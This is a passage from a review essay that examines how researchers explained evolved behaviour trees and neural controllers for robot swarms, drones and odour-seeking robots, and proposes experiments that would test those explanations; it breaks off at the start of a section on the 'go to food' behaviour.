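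But the changes to B2 could also have raised the score. When there is no blue in view, the original robot drives in a small circle and takes 2.9 seconds to turn all the way round. The retuned robot almost spins on the spot and takes 1.9 seconds, so it should find the frisbee sooner. The larger camera weight also makes its steering more even between left and right. When the frisbee fills the centre of the image and one side, the original robot steers 10.5° towards it on the left but only 7.6° on the right. The retuned robot steers 9.9° and 8.8°.

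Jones and colleagues changed all four constants and reported only the combined result. Straighter pushing, faster searching and more even corrections could each account for some of the improvement. Running the tree with the new B1 constants and the old B2 constants, then the reverse, would help separate these contributions.

With the retuned tree, the swarm pushes the frisbee faster than before, but its score no longer grows more than proportionally as robots are added. The thesis describes this as a cost of the improvement. However, a single robot scores 0.12, so proportional growth would require nine robots to score 1.08, and the maximum possible score is about 0.71. The change in scaling therefore doesn't mean that the robots have stopped helping each other.

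### Untested on real robots

Jones and colleagues report results for the retuned tree only from simulation. Scheper and colleagues, by contrast, used their reading of the DelFly's tree to repair its behaviour on the real drone.

Even the original 806768 has had little testing on hardware. In the last segment of run 11, the real swarm scored 0.200, while the same mixture of trees averaged 0.258 in simulation. That single score does not test the two-robot explanation separately.

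The retuned constants may also depend more on the simulator's accuracy. A robot searching with the new B2 turns at about 187° per second, up from 125°. Jones had found that the real camera detected the frisbee less accurately as the robot turned faster, whereas the simulated camera always detected it perfectly. The real camera's average error stayed below 10% of the maximum possible error even at high speeds, so the retuned tree might still work well. A few runs on the real robots would have helped to check this.

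### Would a wrong explanation have worked?

The retuning is weaker evidence for the explanation than it might seem, because someone who misunderstood B1 could have found similar constants by trying values and keeping those that raised the score. The reduced nine-node tree had only four constants to adjust, and the simulator could score each attempt quickly. The paper does not report how many combinations the team tried or compare their tuning with an automatic search over the same four constants.

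The reduction was useful because tuning four constants is much easier than working out which of 134 nodes matter. But this benefit would exist even if nobody could explain how the remaining nodes worked together.

Stronger evidence would come from testing predictions that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong. For example, the equation implies that doubling both compass weights in B1 should make almost no difference to the score, because the steering rule shortens the goal to the same length. Someone who thought that a larger forward weight made the robot push harder would expect the score to change.

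A more revealing test would change the sign of the sideways weight. With a weight of −2 instead of 2, a robot that strayed from the target direction under B1 would turn back towards it. If veering is simply a flaw, the change should work even better than the retuned tree. Jones and colleagues reduced the veering but kept its direction, and do not report trying a negative weight.

Moderate veering might help the robot get into position to push the frisbee. A robot can push the frisbee to the right only from the frisbee's left side, so if the frisbee is drifting left, the robot may first have to steer further left to get round it. B1 could help with this because it makes the robot steer further in the direction it is already straying, but too much veering would send the robot into a circle.

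Other evolved trees give this idea some support. Tree 906737 and six trees from run 6, a separate evolutionary search, also turn further away from the target direction when they face the frisbee. This could be a coincidence, or trees of this kind may be easier to evolve because the compass vector points towards the wrong end. Simulating one robot and then nine with sideways weights of −2, 0, 2 and 6.55, with everything else unchanged, would help show whether the veering is a flaw or part of how the tree works.

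## Search strategies explained by watching which branches run

In the kilobot and frisbee studies, each robot ran its own tree, and the analyst had to work out how the robots would affect one another. In *Evolving behaviour trees for supervisory control of robot swarms*, Hogg, Hauert and colleagues (2020) evolved a single tree that sends commands to a whole swarm. The tree replaces a human supervisor who watches ten simulated robots search a building and tells them all which way to go.

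The team explained one of these trees by running it and colouring each node by what it returned. They also ran every evolved tree on maps it had not evolved on, which gives some evidence about whether their explanation is right.

### One tree for ten robots

The simulated area is 40 m square. The robots are points that move at 0.5 m/s with some random motion, and they steer away from walls and each other. They start inside a 3 m square at the centre and have 800 seconds to find a set of targets. A target counts as found when any robot comes within 5 m of it.

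Of the three maps, X is open, while Y and Z have internal walls. Each map has five alternative sets of target positions, labelled a to e, which makes 15 scenarios. "Y-b" refers both to the scenario with map Y and target set b and to the best tree that evolved in it.

The tree reads only three registers:

- *μx*, the average east-west position of the robots, in metres east of the centre
- *μy*, the average north-south position, in metres north of the centre
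- *σ*, the spread, which is the average distance between two robots

*μx* and *μy* are the coordinates of the swarm's centre of mass. The printed formula for the spread subtracts the squared north-south distance when it should add it, which is presumably a misprint.

Each condition compares one register with a threshold. Thresholds for the centre of mass run from −18 to 18 in steps of 2, and those for the spread from 1 to 16 in steps of 1. The search could choose from 108 conditions and nine actions: disperse, or move in one of the eight compass directions. No register holds the position of a wall, a target or an individual robot.

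Hogg and colleagues scored each run as follows:

*F* = (1/*N*) Σ 0.95^(*t*/*d*)

Here *N* is the number of targets, *t* is the time step at which the swarm finds a target, and *d* is that target's distance from the start. Targets the swarm never finds add nothing. A target 20 m away is worth 0.90 at step 40 and 0.60 at step 200. A target 10 m away is worth 0.36 at step 200, so the score allows more time for distant targets.

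Each generation had 100 trees, and each tree's fitness was averaged over five runs. The team capped trees at 35 nodes, which keeps them far smaller than the 134-node frisbee tree, but there is no fitness penalty for redundant nodes in a tree below the cap.

In every scenario, the best tree combined several actions and scored well above a swarm that only dispersed. Some trees also had the target positions built into them. On the open map with target sets d and e, the evolved trees sent the swarm straight to the corners that held the targets. The robots could not detect targets, so these directions must have come from the evolutionary search, which kept the ones that happened to lead to the right corners.

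### Four phases on map Y

Hogg and colleagues explained a tree by animating it during a simulation. A node turns green when it returns success and red when it returns failure, and stays white if the tick has not reached it. NVIDIA's *User Guide* for its behaviour-tree editor describes failure as normal control flow, so a red node does not indicate a fault.

The team used this method on solution Y-b and divided its strategy into four phases.

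| Phase | Order to the swarm | Condition that ends the phase | Movement on map Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | west | *μy* > 2 | robots reach the west wall and some turn north towards the upper corridor |
| 2 | east | *μx* > 14 | robots travel east along the upper and central corridors |
| 3 | south | *σ* no longer above 15 | robots at the east wall enter the bottom corridor |
| 4 | west | none (end of run) | robots travel west along the bottom corridor |

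The swarm's westward journey ends when the robots' average distance north of the centre line exceeds 2 m. On map Y, this condition works as an indirect test for whether the swarm has reached the west wall and started to enter the upper corridor, because robots that reach the wall can go no further west and some of them head north. In a swarm of ten, four robots 6 m north of the centre line would be enough to meet the condition if the other six were on the line.

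The order to go east comes while some robots are still in the central corridor, so the swarm searches two corridors at once. Hogg and colleagues point out that this also puts some robots in position to enter the bottom corridor later. A person directing the swarm might well have waited for all ten robots to enter the upper corridor.

The animation shows when a condition changes from red to green but not the value behind it, which matters for the end of phase 3. Two tight groups of five robots would have to be 27 m apart to produce a spread of 15 m. For the spread to exceed 15 m during phase 3, the swarm must be stretched across much of the building soon after its average position has reached the east side. This is possible if the robots are strung out from north to south. A graph of the spread next to the coloured tree would show whether the spread stays above 15 m for most of the phase or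 only briefly.

### Every solution in every scenario

Hogg and colleagues then ran all 15 solutions in all 15 scenarios, 300 times each, for a total of 67,500 simulations. Fitness lies between 0 and 1, so an average over 300 runs has a standard error of at most about 0.03, and luck in individual runs does not explain large differences between these averages. However, the comparison uses only one tree for each scenario, and another evolutionary search on the same map might have produced a tree that performed differently in the other scenarios.

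Trees from the open map did badly on the two maps with walls, while trees from the walled maps generally did much better on other maps. The team named Y-a, Y-b and Z-d as solutions that worked well in many scenarios. However, Y-b scored very well on maps Y and Z but poorly on map X, which was the easiest map for most other trees.

The first condition in Y-b may explain why the swarm never searches the eastern half of the open map. Nothing at the west wall favours north over south. The robots push each other apart in both directions, so *μy* stays near zero and the condition for leaving phase 1 never holds. The swarm can reach the wall in about 40 seconds, but it keeps receiving the order to go west for the remaining twelve minutes or so.

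Hogg and colleagues contrast this with Y-a, which also sweeps the swarm east and west. Y-a changes direction when *μx* indicates that the swarm has reached an end wall. All three maps have outer walls in the same places, so this condition can hold on any of them. Y-a also relies on the robots' own obstacle avoidance to get them around internal walls. It performed well in every scenario on maps X and Y and slightly less well on map Z.

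The team concluded that the centre of mass is a better basis than the spread for strategies that have to work on several maps, because walls affect how far a swarm can spread out. Some trees from the open map swept like Y-a but used the spread to decide when to turn, and they did poorly among walls. However, the condition that stops Y-b also tests the centre of mass, so the choice of register seems to matter less than whether the condition depends on something that all the maps share. Y-a depends on the outer walls, which every map has, while Y-b depends on an internal layout that pushes robots north.

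The 15 scenarios also provide less evidence about Y-b than 15 independent tests would. The tree receives no information about the targets, so on a given map it moves the swarm the same way, apart from random variation, whichever target set is used. Its results with the five target sets on map X therefore all measure the same pattern of movement.

Y-b succeeds on map Z, so if the published account is right, the walls there must also raise *μy* above 2. Hogg and colleagues do not report checking this, though the same animation could have shown it.

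### An explanation that came after the result

Hogg and colleagues use the condition *μy* > 2 to explain scores they already had. They do not report making any prediction from the tree before the transfer test.

The order matters because the test produced 225 average scores. Someone who already knows that a score is low can usually find a condition in the tree that seems to account for it, and can choose to discuss the cases where the explanation is neatest. If the team had written down beforehand that Y-b would get stuck on map X and Y-a would not, the test could have proved them wrong. Scheper and colleagues did predict that the DelFly's tree depended on the shape of the room, but they did not test this in their paper.

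The explanation of Y-b is still better than most post hoc explanations. It follows from the tree that if *μy* never exceeds 2, the swarm never gets the order to go east. But the explanation also depends on *μy* staying below 2 on the open map, which is a claim about the robots that a low score does not establish. Y-b would also score badly if the swarm left phase 1 and got stuck later, for example because its average position never got as far east as 14 m.

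The paper does not include several tests that would help. The easiest would be to animate Y-b on map X. The condition should stay red for almost all of a typical run. If random motion carries *μy* above 2, the order to go east should follow immediately.

A stronger test would change only that condition, for example by replacing *μy* > 2 with *μy* > −18, which is almost always true. If the published account is right, the swarm should then head east immediately, pass *μx* = 14 on the open map after roughly half a minute, and turn south. It would search parts of the map that it never reaches with the original tree, so its score on map X should rise with most target sets. On map Y, the score should fall because the swarm would leave before any robots had reached the upper corridor.

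A control would make this more convincing. The experimenter could change the threshold for the spread from 15 to 14 instead. This should not change the score on map X, since the account implies that the tree never reaches phase 3 there. If the score did change, the account would be wrong or incomplete.

If *μy* > 2 were replaced with a direct test for the west wall, such as *μx* < −14, the result would depend on whether the tree reconsiders everything at each tick, which Hogg and colleagues do not specify. Soon after the swarm turned east, *μx* would rise above −14 and the new condition would fail. A tree that reconsiders everything at each tick might then send the swarm straight back to the wall.

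Y-a suggests that something preserves the last order. Halfway across the map, *μx* is zero whether the swarm is going east or west, so its current value alone cannot determine the direction. Either some nodes have memory or the robots keep following their last order until they receive a new one. An experimenter would have to find out which before interpreting the result.

Another option is to keep the tree and flip map Y from north to south. The flipped building has the same corridors and walking distances, but robots at the west wall would now turn south. *μy* would fall, and Y-b should wait at the wall as it does on the open map. Y-a should do about as well as before. This comparison changes only the direction in which the robots leave the west wall, whereas maps X and Y differ in many ways. A large drop in performance for Y-b alone would therefore be hard to explain otherwise.

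### Asking why one branch ran and another did not

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) automates a related kind of reasoning. Its program answers questions of the form "why A and not B?" about a recorded run. It builds a causal model of the tree's nodes and the state of the world, then changes one value at a time to see whether B would have happened. If no single change is enough, it can try combinations.

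For Y-b on the open map, the question would be why the swarm was ordered west and not east. The answer might be that *μy* was 0.3, and that the order would have been east if *μy* had been above 2. The tree alone is enough to support this answer. To trace the cause back to the missing walls, the program would also need a model of how walls affect the robots' movement. Love and colleagues show that their program misses causes when the model leaves out a link of this kind.

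Another test checks the program's explanations against an answer the experimenter already knows. The experimenter changes one variable at the start of a simulation, reruns the tree and finds the first point at which it behaves differently. The program then has to explain that difference, and passes if its list of explanations includes the changed variable. It passed in all 687 cases where a change affected the behaviour of a randomly generated tree, and in all 196 such cases with a 33-node tree that ran a simulated memory exercise.

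Two facts make the perfect score less impressive. In the memory exercise, the program listed almost ten explanations on average and sometimes as many as 37, so the right one could be hard to pick out. The experimenters had also built the program's model of the user from the same rules as the simulation, whereas an analyst of a real swarm would have to estimate how robots behave near walls and could get it wrong.

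The test would still suit Hogg and colleagues' trees. One person could secretly move a wall or alter a threshold, and another could try to identify the change from the tree and its coloured trace. The program assumes that the tree and the world are deterministic, but Hogg and colleagues' robots are not. Love and colleagues handled randomness in the memory exercise by fixing the random numbers in advance, and the same should work for a simulated swarm.

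### What a trace leaves out

Tools for recording which nodes run are now widely available. The C++ library BehaviorTree.CPP can record and replay every change in a node's state, according to ROS Index, a software directory for the Robot Operating System (ROS). *bt_tools*, a set of ROS programs, uses such a recording to draw the tree, labelling each node with its return states and the number of times it ran. It also calculates coverage, the percentage of nodes that ran at least once.

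High coverage can be misleading, as in the case of Y-b. Its trace on map Y shows the condition *μy* > 2 as red during phase 1 and green afterwards, so the recording covers both possible results. But it contains no run in which the condition stays red permanently, because the walls on map Y always end the wait. Someone who watched only these animations would see phase 1 as a short first step and could easily miss that it might never end.

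A trace also gives little information about white nodes. A node may be white because it can never run, or because the right situation has not come up yet. In a sequence, when one child fails, every child to its right stays white, so the trace does not show whether those later conditions would have passed.

Hogg and colleagues shortened each of their published trees by removing redundant parts that "are not activated", but did not specify whether those parts could never run or just did not run in the simulations they watched. Jones's rewrite rules for the frisbee trees remove a node only when the structure of the tree guarantees that it makes no difference. Removing whatever stays white in the observed runs is riskier. It also guarantees 100% coverage of the shortened tree in those same runs, so that figure would not reveal a mistaken removal.

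For example, a branch that sends the swarm east when *μx* is below −18 might never run on map Y but might get the swarm out of phase 1 on the open map. Y-b's low score on map X suggests that the full tree had no useful branch of this kind, but running both versions on every map would have shown whether it did.

Different situations can also produce the same trace. In Love and colleagues' experiments with random trees, 1,113 of 1,800 changes to a starting variable made no difference to which nodes ran, what they returned or which actions they chose. Many of those variables might matter from another starting point. For Y-b, a run in which *μy* peaks at 1.9 produces the same colours as one in which it stays at zero, although a slightly different wall would end phase 1 only in the first run.

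Adding more recordings helps only if they include new situations. The transfer test was useful because it put Y-b in a place it had never been in during its evolution. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) argues that trees in critical applications also need proofs of safety properties, which can cover situations that nobody has recorded. A proof could show that Y-b's swarm never gets the order to go east unless *μy* has exceeded 2. To prove that the swarm will eventually get that order in a particular building, the analyst would also need a model of the robots and the walls.

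## Reverse-engineering evolved neural controllers

Researchers who evolve behaviour trees usually justify the choice by contrasting the trees with neural networks. A neural network is made of simple units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and outputs a number that depends on the total. In an evolved network, the evolutionary search sets the weights, and a single weight rarely means anything on its own.

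In the kilobot study, Jones and colleagues call evolved networks black boxes whose behaviour nobody can predict without testing them. They argue that any tree can be analysed like a computer program. *Evolving State Machines as Robot Controllers*, a thesis that proposes a different alternative to networks, holds that a person cannot fully understand how a multilayer network works internally. Scheper and colleagues accept that people can analyse evolved networks, but object that the networks are hard to adjust by hand.

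At least three teams had explained evolved neural networks before the DelFly and kilobot papers appeared. Guido de Croon was on one of these teams and Sabine Hauert was on another. Both later evolved behaviour trees. De Croon co-wrote the DelFly paper, and Hauert co-wrote the kilobot and frisbee papers.

### Two patches of an image

In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) evolved visual controllers on a real robot instead of in a simulator. The robot, a cylinder 15 cm across, hung from a motorised frame that moved it around a dark arena. Its camera pointed down at an angled mirror, which turned to match the robot's heading.

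The search determined the size and position of three circular patches in the 64 × 64 image. The network received the average brightness of each patch, from 0 to 15, along with signals from four touch sensors, and set the speeds of two imaginary wheels. The search also determined the number of neurons and the connections between them.

One task was to drive to a white paper target 22 cm wide. The team then replaced the paper with a white cylinder and pushed it around the arena. The best controller followed the cylinder smoothly, although it had evolved only with stationary targets. To find out how, Harvey and colleagues identified the neurons and connections that affected the robot's movement, traced the feedback loops among them, and worked out what the network did at different levels of brightness. They found that the third patch played no part.

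| Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| dark | dark | turns on the spot |
| dark | fairly bright | drives in a circle of medium radius |
| dark | very bright | turns on the spot |
| bright | any | drives straight |

The robot turns until the target appears in patch 1, then drives towards it, and turns again if it loses the target. The team attributes the smooth tracking to the wide circle in the second row. The table is about as easy to follow as the one for the DelFly's three turns.

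A software error had switched off the touch sensors and left one touch neuron producing random noise between 0 and 0.25. The analysis also showed that the evolved network used this noise in the loops that turned the robot on the spot. Anyone who relied on the neuron's label would have thought the robot was responding to bumps. The Xpuck's test for blue on the left was misleading in the same way, so this problem is not limited to networks.

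In another experiment, the robot had to approach a white triangle and avoid a rectangle of the same height and width. After about 15 generations, the best controller did this from all four starting positions, again using only two patches. It drove forward when patch 2 was bright and patch 1 was dark, and turned in the other cases the team describes. As the robot neared the rectangle, both patches filled with white and it turned away. Patch 1 also brightened near the triangle, but because of the triangle's shape, a small turn was enough to darken the patch again.

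The robot chose between the shapes using the averages of two 25-pixel patches, and no part of the controller detects triangles as such. The two patches cover 50 of the 4,096 pixels in the robot's image.

Harvey and colleagues give no success rates for these controllers, and they explained the tracking after seeing it. They could easily have checked the explanation by fixing one input. If the software had held patch 1 at zero, for example, the robot should have stopped turning away from the rectangle. They report no such test, and no attempt to build a new controller from their explanation.

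### Rebuilding an odour search

A later team did build new controllers from its explanations. In *Evolutionary robotics approach to odor source localization*, de Croon, O'Connor and colleagues (2013) evolved a neural network for a simulated robot looking for a methane leak on Mars. The network has 180 connections and ten hidden neurons, which sit between the inputs and the outputs. The hidden neurons feed back into one another and respond at different speeds, so the network has a memory.

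The robot had one chemical sensor and one wind sensor. Software turned their readings into four inputs, one of which was the relative change in concentration:

*s*₁ = (*c* − *m*) / *m*

Here *c* is the current concentration and *m* is a running average, which the software updated every half second to 0.9*m* + 0.1*c*. Another input was the rescaled running average, and the other two described the angle between the wind and the robot's heading. The network's four outputs controlled the robot's speed and turning and signalled when it had found the source.

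The team evolved separate controllers for low and high turbulence. In low turbulence the methane formed a fairly continuous plume. Each controller had 20 minutes to find the source, and the team counted how often the robot ended within 6 m of it.

To explain the controller for low turbulence, de Croon and colleagues first removed the odour. The robot held a course at about 52° to the steady wind, which would take it diagonally across the area until it met a plume. They then measured its heading inside the plume over 30 runs. It mostly travelled at about right angles to the direction in which the concentration rose most steeply, whereas a robot climbing towards higher concentrations would have followed that direction.

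The robot was following a line of equal concentration along the side of the plume. It turned right when the concentration rose and left when it fell. It turned more sharply left when the wind was behind it, so it spiralled in towards the source instead of following the line round it and away again. When the team froze the plume in place, the robot's path followed one of these lines closely.

In high turbulence the methane came in separate puffs rather than a continuous line the robot could follow. The team put the robot in clean air and simulated a puff by overriding its chemical sensor for five seconds. The robot made two loops and took 125 seconds to return to its normal search. In a real plume, another puff during these loops would trigger new ones, usually closer to the source. Once the robot was just downwind of the source, it would keep meeting puffs and circling there.

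De Croon and colleagues wrote each explanation as a finite state machine, a controller that is always in one of a few named modes and switches between them under set conditions. For instance, the machine for high turbulence moves across the wind until it detects odour, heads back, makes two clockwise circles, and resumes its search if it has detected nothing more. They ran each machine 1,000 times, as they had with the networks.

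| Robot ends within 6 m of the source | Low turbulence | High turbulence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved network | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| Rebuilt state machine | 95.3% | 69.9% |

De Croon and colleagues describe the first pair of results as a close match and the second as evidence that the machine covers at least the basic principles. The two cases look more alike when compared by failure rate, which rises from 2.6% for the network to 4.7% for the rebuilt machine in low turbulence, and from 15.7% to 30.1% in high turbulence. Each machine therefore fails nearly twice as often as its network. If the runs were independent, even the smaller gap would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Each machine seems to leave out something that helps its network in the harder runs.

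The 14-point gap could come from an incomplete explanation or from poor tuning. The team set the parameters of the high-turbulence machine by hand, and a later article on gas-seeking drones, Robohub's *Sniffy Bug*, warns that state machines can be very sensitive to their parameters, especially in this kind of task. De Croon and colleagues had already used their evolutionary algorithm to tune a rival strategy based on the silkworm moth. Tuning the rebuilt machine the same way would have shown how much of the gap was due to poor settings.

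The moth strategy used two chemical sensors instead of one and started inside the plume, yet it ended within 6 m of the source in only 79.4% of runs in low turbulence and 57.4% in high turbulence. The rebuilt machines did better from harder starting positions, so their success does not just mean that any sensible state machine can do the task.

### How the network recognised the source

The scores for the rebuilt machines measure only where the robot ended up, so they do not test the team's account of how the network recognised the source. To test that account, de Croon and colleagues ran a copy of the network alongside the original. The original steered the robot as usual while the copy received altered inputs, and the team examined the copy's signal for having found the source. Altering the original's inputs would have changed the robot's path as well as the signal, making the two effects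 hard to separate.

They measured how well the signal matched the robot's actual closeness to the source using mutual information, which is zero when one signal gives no information about another. In a high-turbulence run, the mutual information was normally 0.46. It fell to zero when they altered either concentration input, so the network needed both.

It also fell to 0.19 when they replaced the wind inputs with readings from 500 seconds earlier. Wind direction is unrelated to the distance to the source, but near the source this robot slows almost to a stop with the wind coming steadily from its right, while elsewhere it loops and the wind readings swing back and forth. Steady wind readings are therefore a sign that the robot has arrived, but only because of the way this robot moves.

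A behaviour tree could contain the same kind of indirect cue. An analyst could easily see a condition on wind direction in the tree, but would still have to watch the robot to learn why the condition helped.

### Twenty aircraft and five behaviours

In *Reverse-engineering of Artificially Evolved Controllers for Swarms of Robots* (2009), Hauert, Zufferey and Floreano rebuilt an evolved controller so that people could adapt it to new situations without running evolution again.

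The task was to connect rescuers at a base with a user somewhere to the north, up to 550 m away, in a simulated disaster area. Twenty small fixed-wing aircraft, each with a radio range of about 100 m, took off one after another and had to form a chain that relayed messages. The aircraft flew at constant speed and height and had no positioning system. Each ran the same neural network, with four hidden neurons and a single output, the turning rate. Its inputs were the aircraft's compass heading and the smallest number of radio hops to the base and to the user. An aircraft with no connection received a hop count of 20.

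The evolved swarm formed a chain, swept it from west to east until it found the user, and then circled to hold the link. Hauert and colleagues plotted how one aircraft moved at different hop counts, and accounted for the swarm with five behaviours:

- An aircraft always turns the same way, but more or less tightly depending on its heading, so its loops drift in a chosen direction.
- While it has a connection to the base, it drifts north.
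- When it loses the connection, it drifts back.
- Its average turning rate differs between these two cases, which moves the chain sideways.
- When it has a connection to both the base and the user, it circles as tightly as it can.

The drift is easy to calculate in the rebuilt controller. An aircraft flies half of each loop with a radius *r*₂, while it faces roughly north, and the other half with a smaller radius *r*₁. It gains 2*r*₂ and loses 2*r*₁ over a path of length π(*r*₁ + *r*₂), so at a flying speed *v* it drifts north at

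*v*′ = 2*v*(*r*₂ − *r*₁) / [π(*r*₁ + *r*₂)]

For a search area of 500 m by 500 m, the team's method gave radii of 16 m and 25 m. At 10 m/s, the drift is 1.4 m/s. The first aircraft takes off about 285 seconds before the last and drifts roughly 398 m in that time. Adding the 100 m radio range gives a reach of 498 m. A similar formula covers the sideways sweep, so a program can calculate all four radii for a new area without simulating the swarm.

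The complete controller fits in a small behaviour tree, although Hauert and colleagues wrote it as an equation:

```
selector
├─ sequence
│   ├─ condition: connection to base and user
│   └─ action: circle tightly
├─ sequence
│   ├─ condition: connection to base
│   └─ action: loop northwards
└─ action: loop southwards
```

This tree has eight nodes, the same number as the DelFly's tree after pruning.

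Hauert and colleagues simulated 100 deployments for each of five search areas and report that the swarms reached the target coverage. In 100 further trials in the 500 m by 500 m area, the swarm found every user. The median chance that a data packet reached the user was 81%, and the links, though intermittent, lasted to the end of every trial.

These results are good evidence for the new controller but weaker evidence about the old one. The team deliberately did not copy the evolved strategy exactly. The evolved chain swings round the base like the hand of a clock, because aircraft at different hop counts move slightly differently. The new controller responds only to whether there is a connection, and the aircraft in its chain move sideways in parallel. The base also changed from a single point to a row of radio beacons along a road. Hauert and colleagues do not report running the evolved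 network in the new setting or the rebuilt controller in the old one, so there are no scores for comparing the two controllers in the same setting.

### What rebuilding can miss

An analyst who turns an explanation into a controller has to specify every step, and an error in the explanation may then show up in the robot's behaviour. None of the tree studies did this. Their reduced trees come from deleting nodes, so a reduced tree can be correct even if its published description is wrong.

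Scheper and colleagues' description of the DelFly's left turn omits the disparity test that comes first. A programmer working from the description alone could easily write a controller that turned left at any visible window. Its flight paths would differ from the evolved tree's, and the difference would have given the team a reason to correct the description.

Rebuilding a controller is a weaker test of whether an explanation is complete. Two controllers can succeed equally often in different ways, so an explanation of the mechanism can be wrong even when the success rates closely match. A stricter comparison would run the network and the rebuilt controller from the same starting positions and check whether they fail in the same runs. Another would feed both the same recorded sensor readings and compare their motor commands at each step. De Croon and colleagues report neither comparison.

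The analyst's skill can also hide a gap in the explanation. Someone who knows how to find gas leaks may tune a rebuilt controller until it works, and thereby add a feature the network never had. One safeguard would be to give the written explanation to an engineer who has not seen the network, and to allow no changes once testing begins.

The high-turbulence machine shows that poor results are ambiguous too, because a correct explanation can fail through bad settings. The machine also leaves out details that de Croon and colleagues noticed. The network responds differently to strong and weak puffs, and to a second puff that arrives while the robot is still looping. Adding these responses to the machine one at a time and measuring the score after each would show which accounts for the missing successes.

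### How much of the legibility comes from the inputs

These networks were small, with four or ten hidden neurons in the two cases that ended in a rebuilt controller. They show that the black-box claim doesn't hold for all evolved networks, but it may still hold for large ones. In the University of Bristol's announcement of the frisbee study, Alan Winfield contrasts evolved trees with deep learning, where he considers it almost impossible to understand why a system made a particular decision. An analyst could not plot a network's response to every input if it had thousands of inputs.

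The networks also had few inputs, most of them with a plain meaning. In this respect they resemble the DelFly's tree.

| Controller | What it received | What it set |
|---|---|---|
| DelFly tree | four numbers computed from camera images | rudder |
| Triangle network | brightness of three image patches, four touch signals | two wheel speeds |
| Odour network | four numbers computed from odour and wind readings | speed, turning, source signal |
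| Relay network | heading, hops to base, hops to user | turning rate |

An evolved tree is readable partly because of work people did before evolution began. The DelFly's two cameras together produce 24,576 pixels, but the tree reads only four registers. One of these holds the window response, so evolution only had to find a threshold for it.

If the tree had read the pixels directly, a person could understand each condition, such as "pixel 7,104 is brighter than 90", and the rule that decides when it runs, and still not realise that the drone was looking for a window. Scheper and colleagues acknowledge this, and they chose processed inputs because the parts of the tree also had to make sense to the user.

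The kilobots had similar help from software that estimates their distance to the food and the nest. Jones and colleagues describe a trade-off between the abilities designers build in and those they leave to evolution.

Named actions simplify a tree in the same way. The eight-node tree for the relay aircraft is short partly because "loop northwards" hides the rule that changes the turning radius with the heading. Writing out each action's conditions and turning rates would make the tree longer and the sweep much harder to see.

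A behaviour tree still has advantages over a neural network. Scheper could prove from the tree that the DelFly never uses the window's position in the image, whatever the camera input. De Croon and colleagues learned which inputs mattered by altering them in particular runs, so their findings may not hold in other runs. Researchers can also repair a tree more directly. The DelFly team changed thresholds in the evolved tree and flew it again, whereas Hauert and colleagues could make such adjustments only by writing a new controller to replace the network.

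### Restrictions and the reality gap

Processed inputs may also prevent evolution from finding unusual solutions. Scheper and colleagues mention this drawback, using Harvey's robot as their example. A designer who wanted a readable controller for that robot might have supplied a register for "triangle ahead", and evolution would then have been unlikely to produce a controller that needed only two patches of brightness.

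They reply that restrictions reduce the number of controllers the search has to explore, and can also narrow the reality gap. They cite a 2014 study by Francesca and colleagues, which compared evolved neural networks with state machines that a program assembled from ready-made modules. The two performed similarly in simulation. On real robots, the networks did significantly worse, while the state machines maintained their performance.

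Scheper and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A network can represent a huge range of behaviours, including many that work only because of errors in the simulator. A controller made from a few fixed modules can represent far fewer, which leaves fewer ways to exploit those errors. Jones and colleagues cited the same argument as an inspiration for their plans to build swarm behaviours from reusable parts.

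The argument supports restricting the search more than it supports any particular format. Francesca and colleagues' state machines differed from the networks in both structure and available modules, so we cannot tell from the result which difference mattered. Restricting the search is also not enough to ensure that a controller works unchanged on a real robot, since the DelFly's tree had processed inputs and still needed retuning for the real drone. Scheper and colleagues partly blame their choice of rudder setting as the output, because its effect in simulation depends on how accurately the simulator models the drone's flight.

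Controllers evolved on real hardware rather than in a simulator can still fail when conditions change. Harvey and colleagues found that controllers evolved in daylight did not work at night under artificial light, and vice versa. Each evaluation lasted about three minutes, so no controller was tested across a day's changes in light.

An experiment on the DelFly could separate the effects of the tree from those of its inputs. The team could evolve a small network that reads the same four registers and sets the same rudder, then compare how much performance each controller loses on the real drone. Analysts who had worked on neither controller could try to predict where each would crash. If they predicted both equally well, most of the legibility would come from the registers.

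## Larger trees, and checks beyond one analyst's reading

Analysts pruned the DelFly, kilobot and frisbee trees to 8, 18 and 9 nodes before explaining them. A more demanding task may need more nodes than anyone can comfortably follow, even after pruning. Two groups have tried to address this by imposing a structure on their trees. Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University evolved small trees and then used them as the leaves of another evolved tree. Two researchers at Brigham Young University wrote rules that build every tree from blocks of the same shape.

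Both groups call their trees readable, but they were judging their own work. A model checker or a test with independent readers can provide evidence that does not depend on one analyst's judgement.

### Evolved trees inside an evolved tree

Montague, Hart and Paechter, in *A Hierarchical Approach to Evolving Behaviour-Trees for Swarm Control*, evolved a foraging controller for nine simulated footbots, which are small robots on tracks and wheels. The nest is a circle of radius 50 mm in the middle of a 500 mm square arena. The food region surrounds the nest, separated from it by a gap of 50 or 70 mm.

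The first layer of the controller consists of six basic behaviours: increase density (how crowded the robots are), go to nest, go to food, and their opposites. Montague, Hart and colleagues had evolved the first three in 2023, in *A Quality-Diversity Approach to Evolving a Repertoire of Diverse Behaviour-Trees*.

Each basic behaviour is itself a tree. Its leaves are conditions, such as whether the shortest route to the food lies to the left, and simple movements, such as forwards or reverse left. Each behaviour's score depended on how much the relevant distance or density changed during 20-second trials.

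The second layer is a tree that the team calls the arbitrator. It can test whether the robot is in the nest, in the food region or carrying food, and its actions are the evolved trees from the first layer. The search scored each arbitrator by deliveries per robot in 100-second trials.

The team also tested whether the arbitrator would benefit from having several trees to choose from for each basic behaviour. They used MAP-Elites, a search method that divides controllers into a grid by how they behave and keeps the best ones in each cell. Their grid separated trees by how much they drove the robot forwards or backwards, how much they turned it clockwise or anticlockwise, and how many conditions they ran for each action. Some arbitrators could use only the best tree for each of the six basic behaviours, which gave them six actions. Others had eight different trees for each behaviour, which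 gave them 48. The team repeated the comparison with trees from a second search method, which evolved several basic behaviours at once.

All four sets of evolved trees led to significantly better foraging than a search that used simple movements directly. Each result came from ten searches, and the team gave the direct search extra generations to equalise computing time. The benefit of having eight versions of each behaviour was less certain: it was statistically significant for the second search method (*p* = 0.03) but not for MAP-Elites (*p* = 0.07).

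The paper gives no node counts for either layer, so the size of a complete controller is unclear. An arbitrator with three evolved trees as leaves may look short, but a full explanation would also require reading those three trees.

### What "go to food" does

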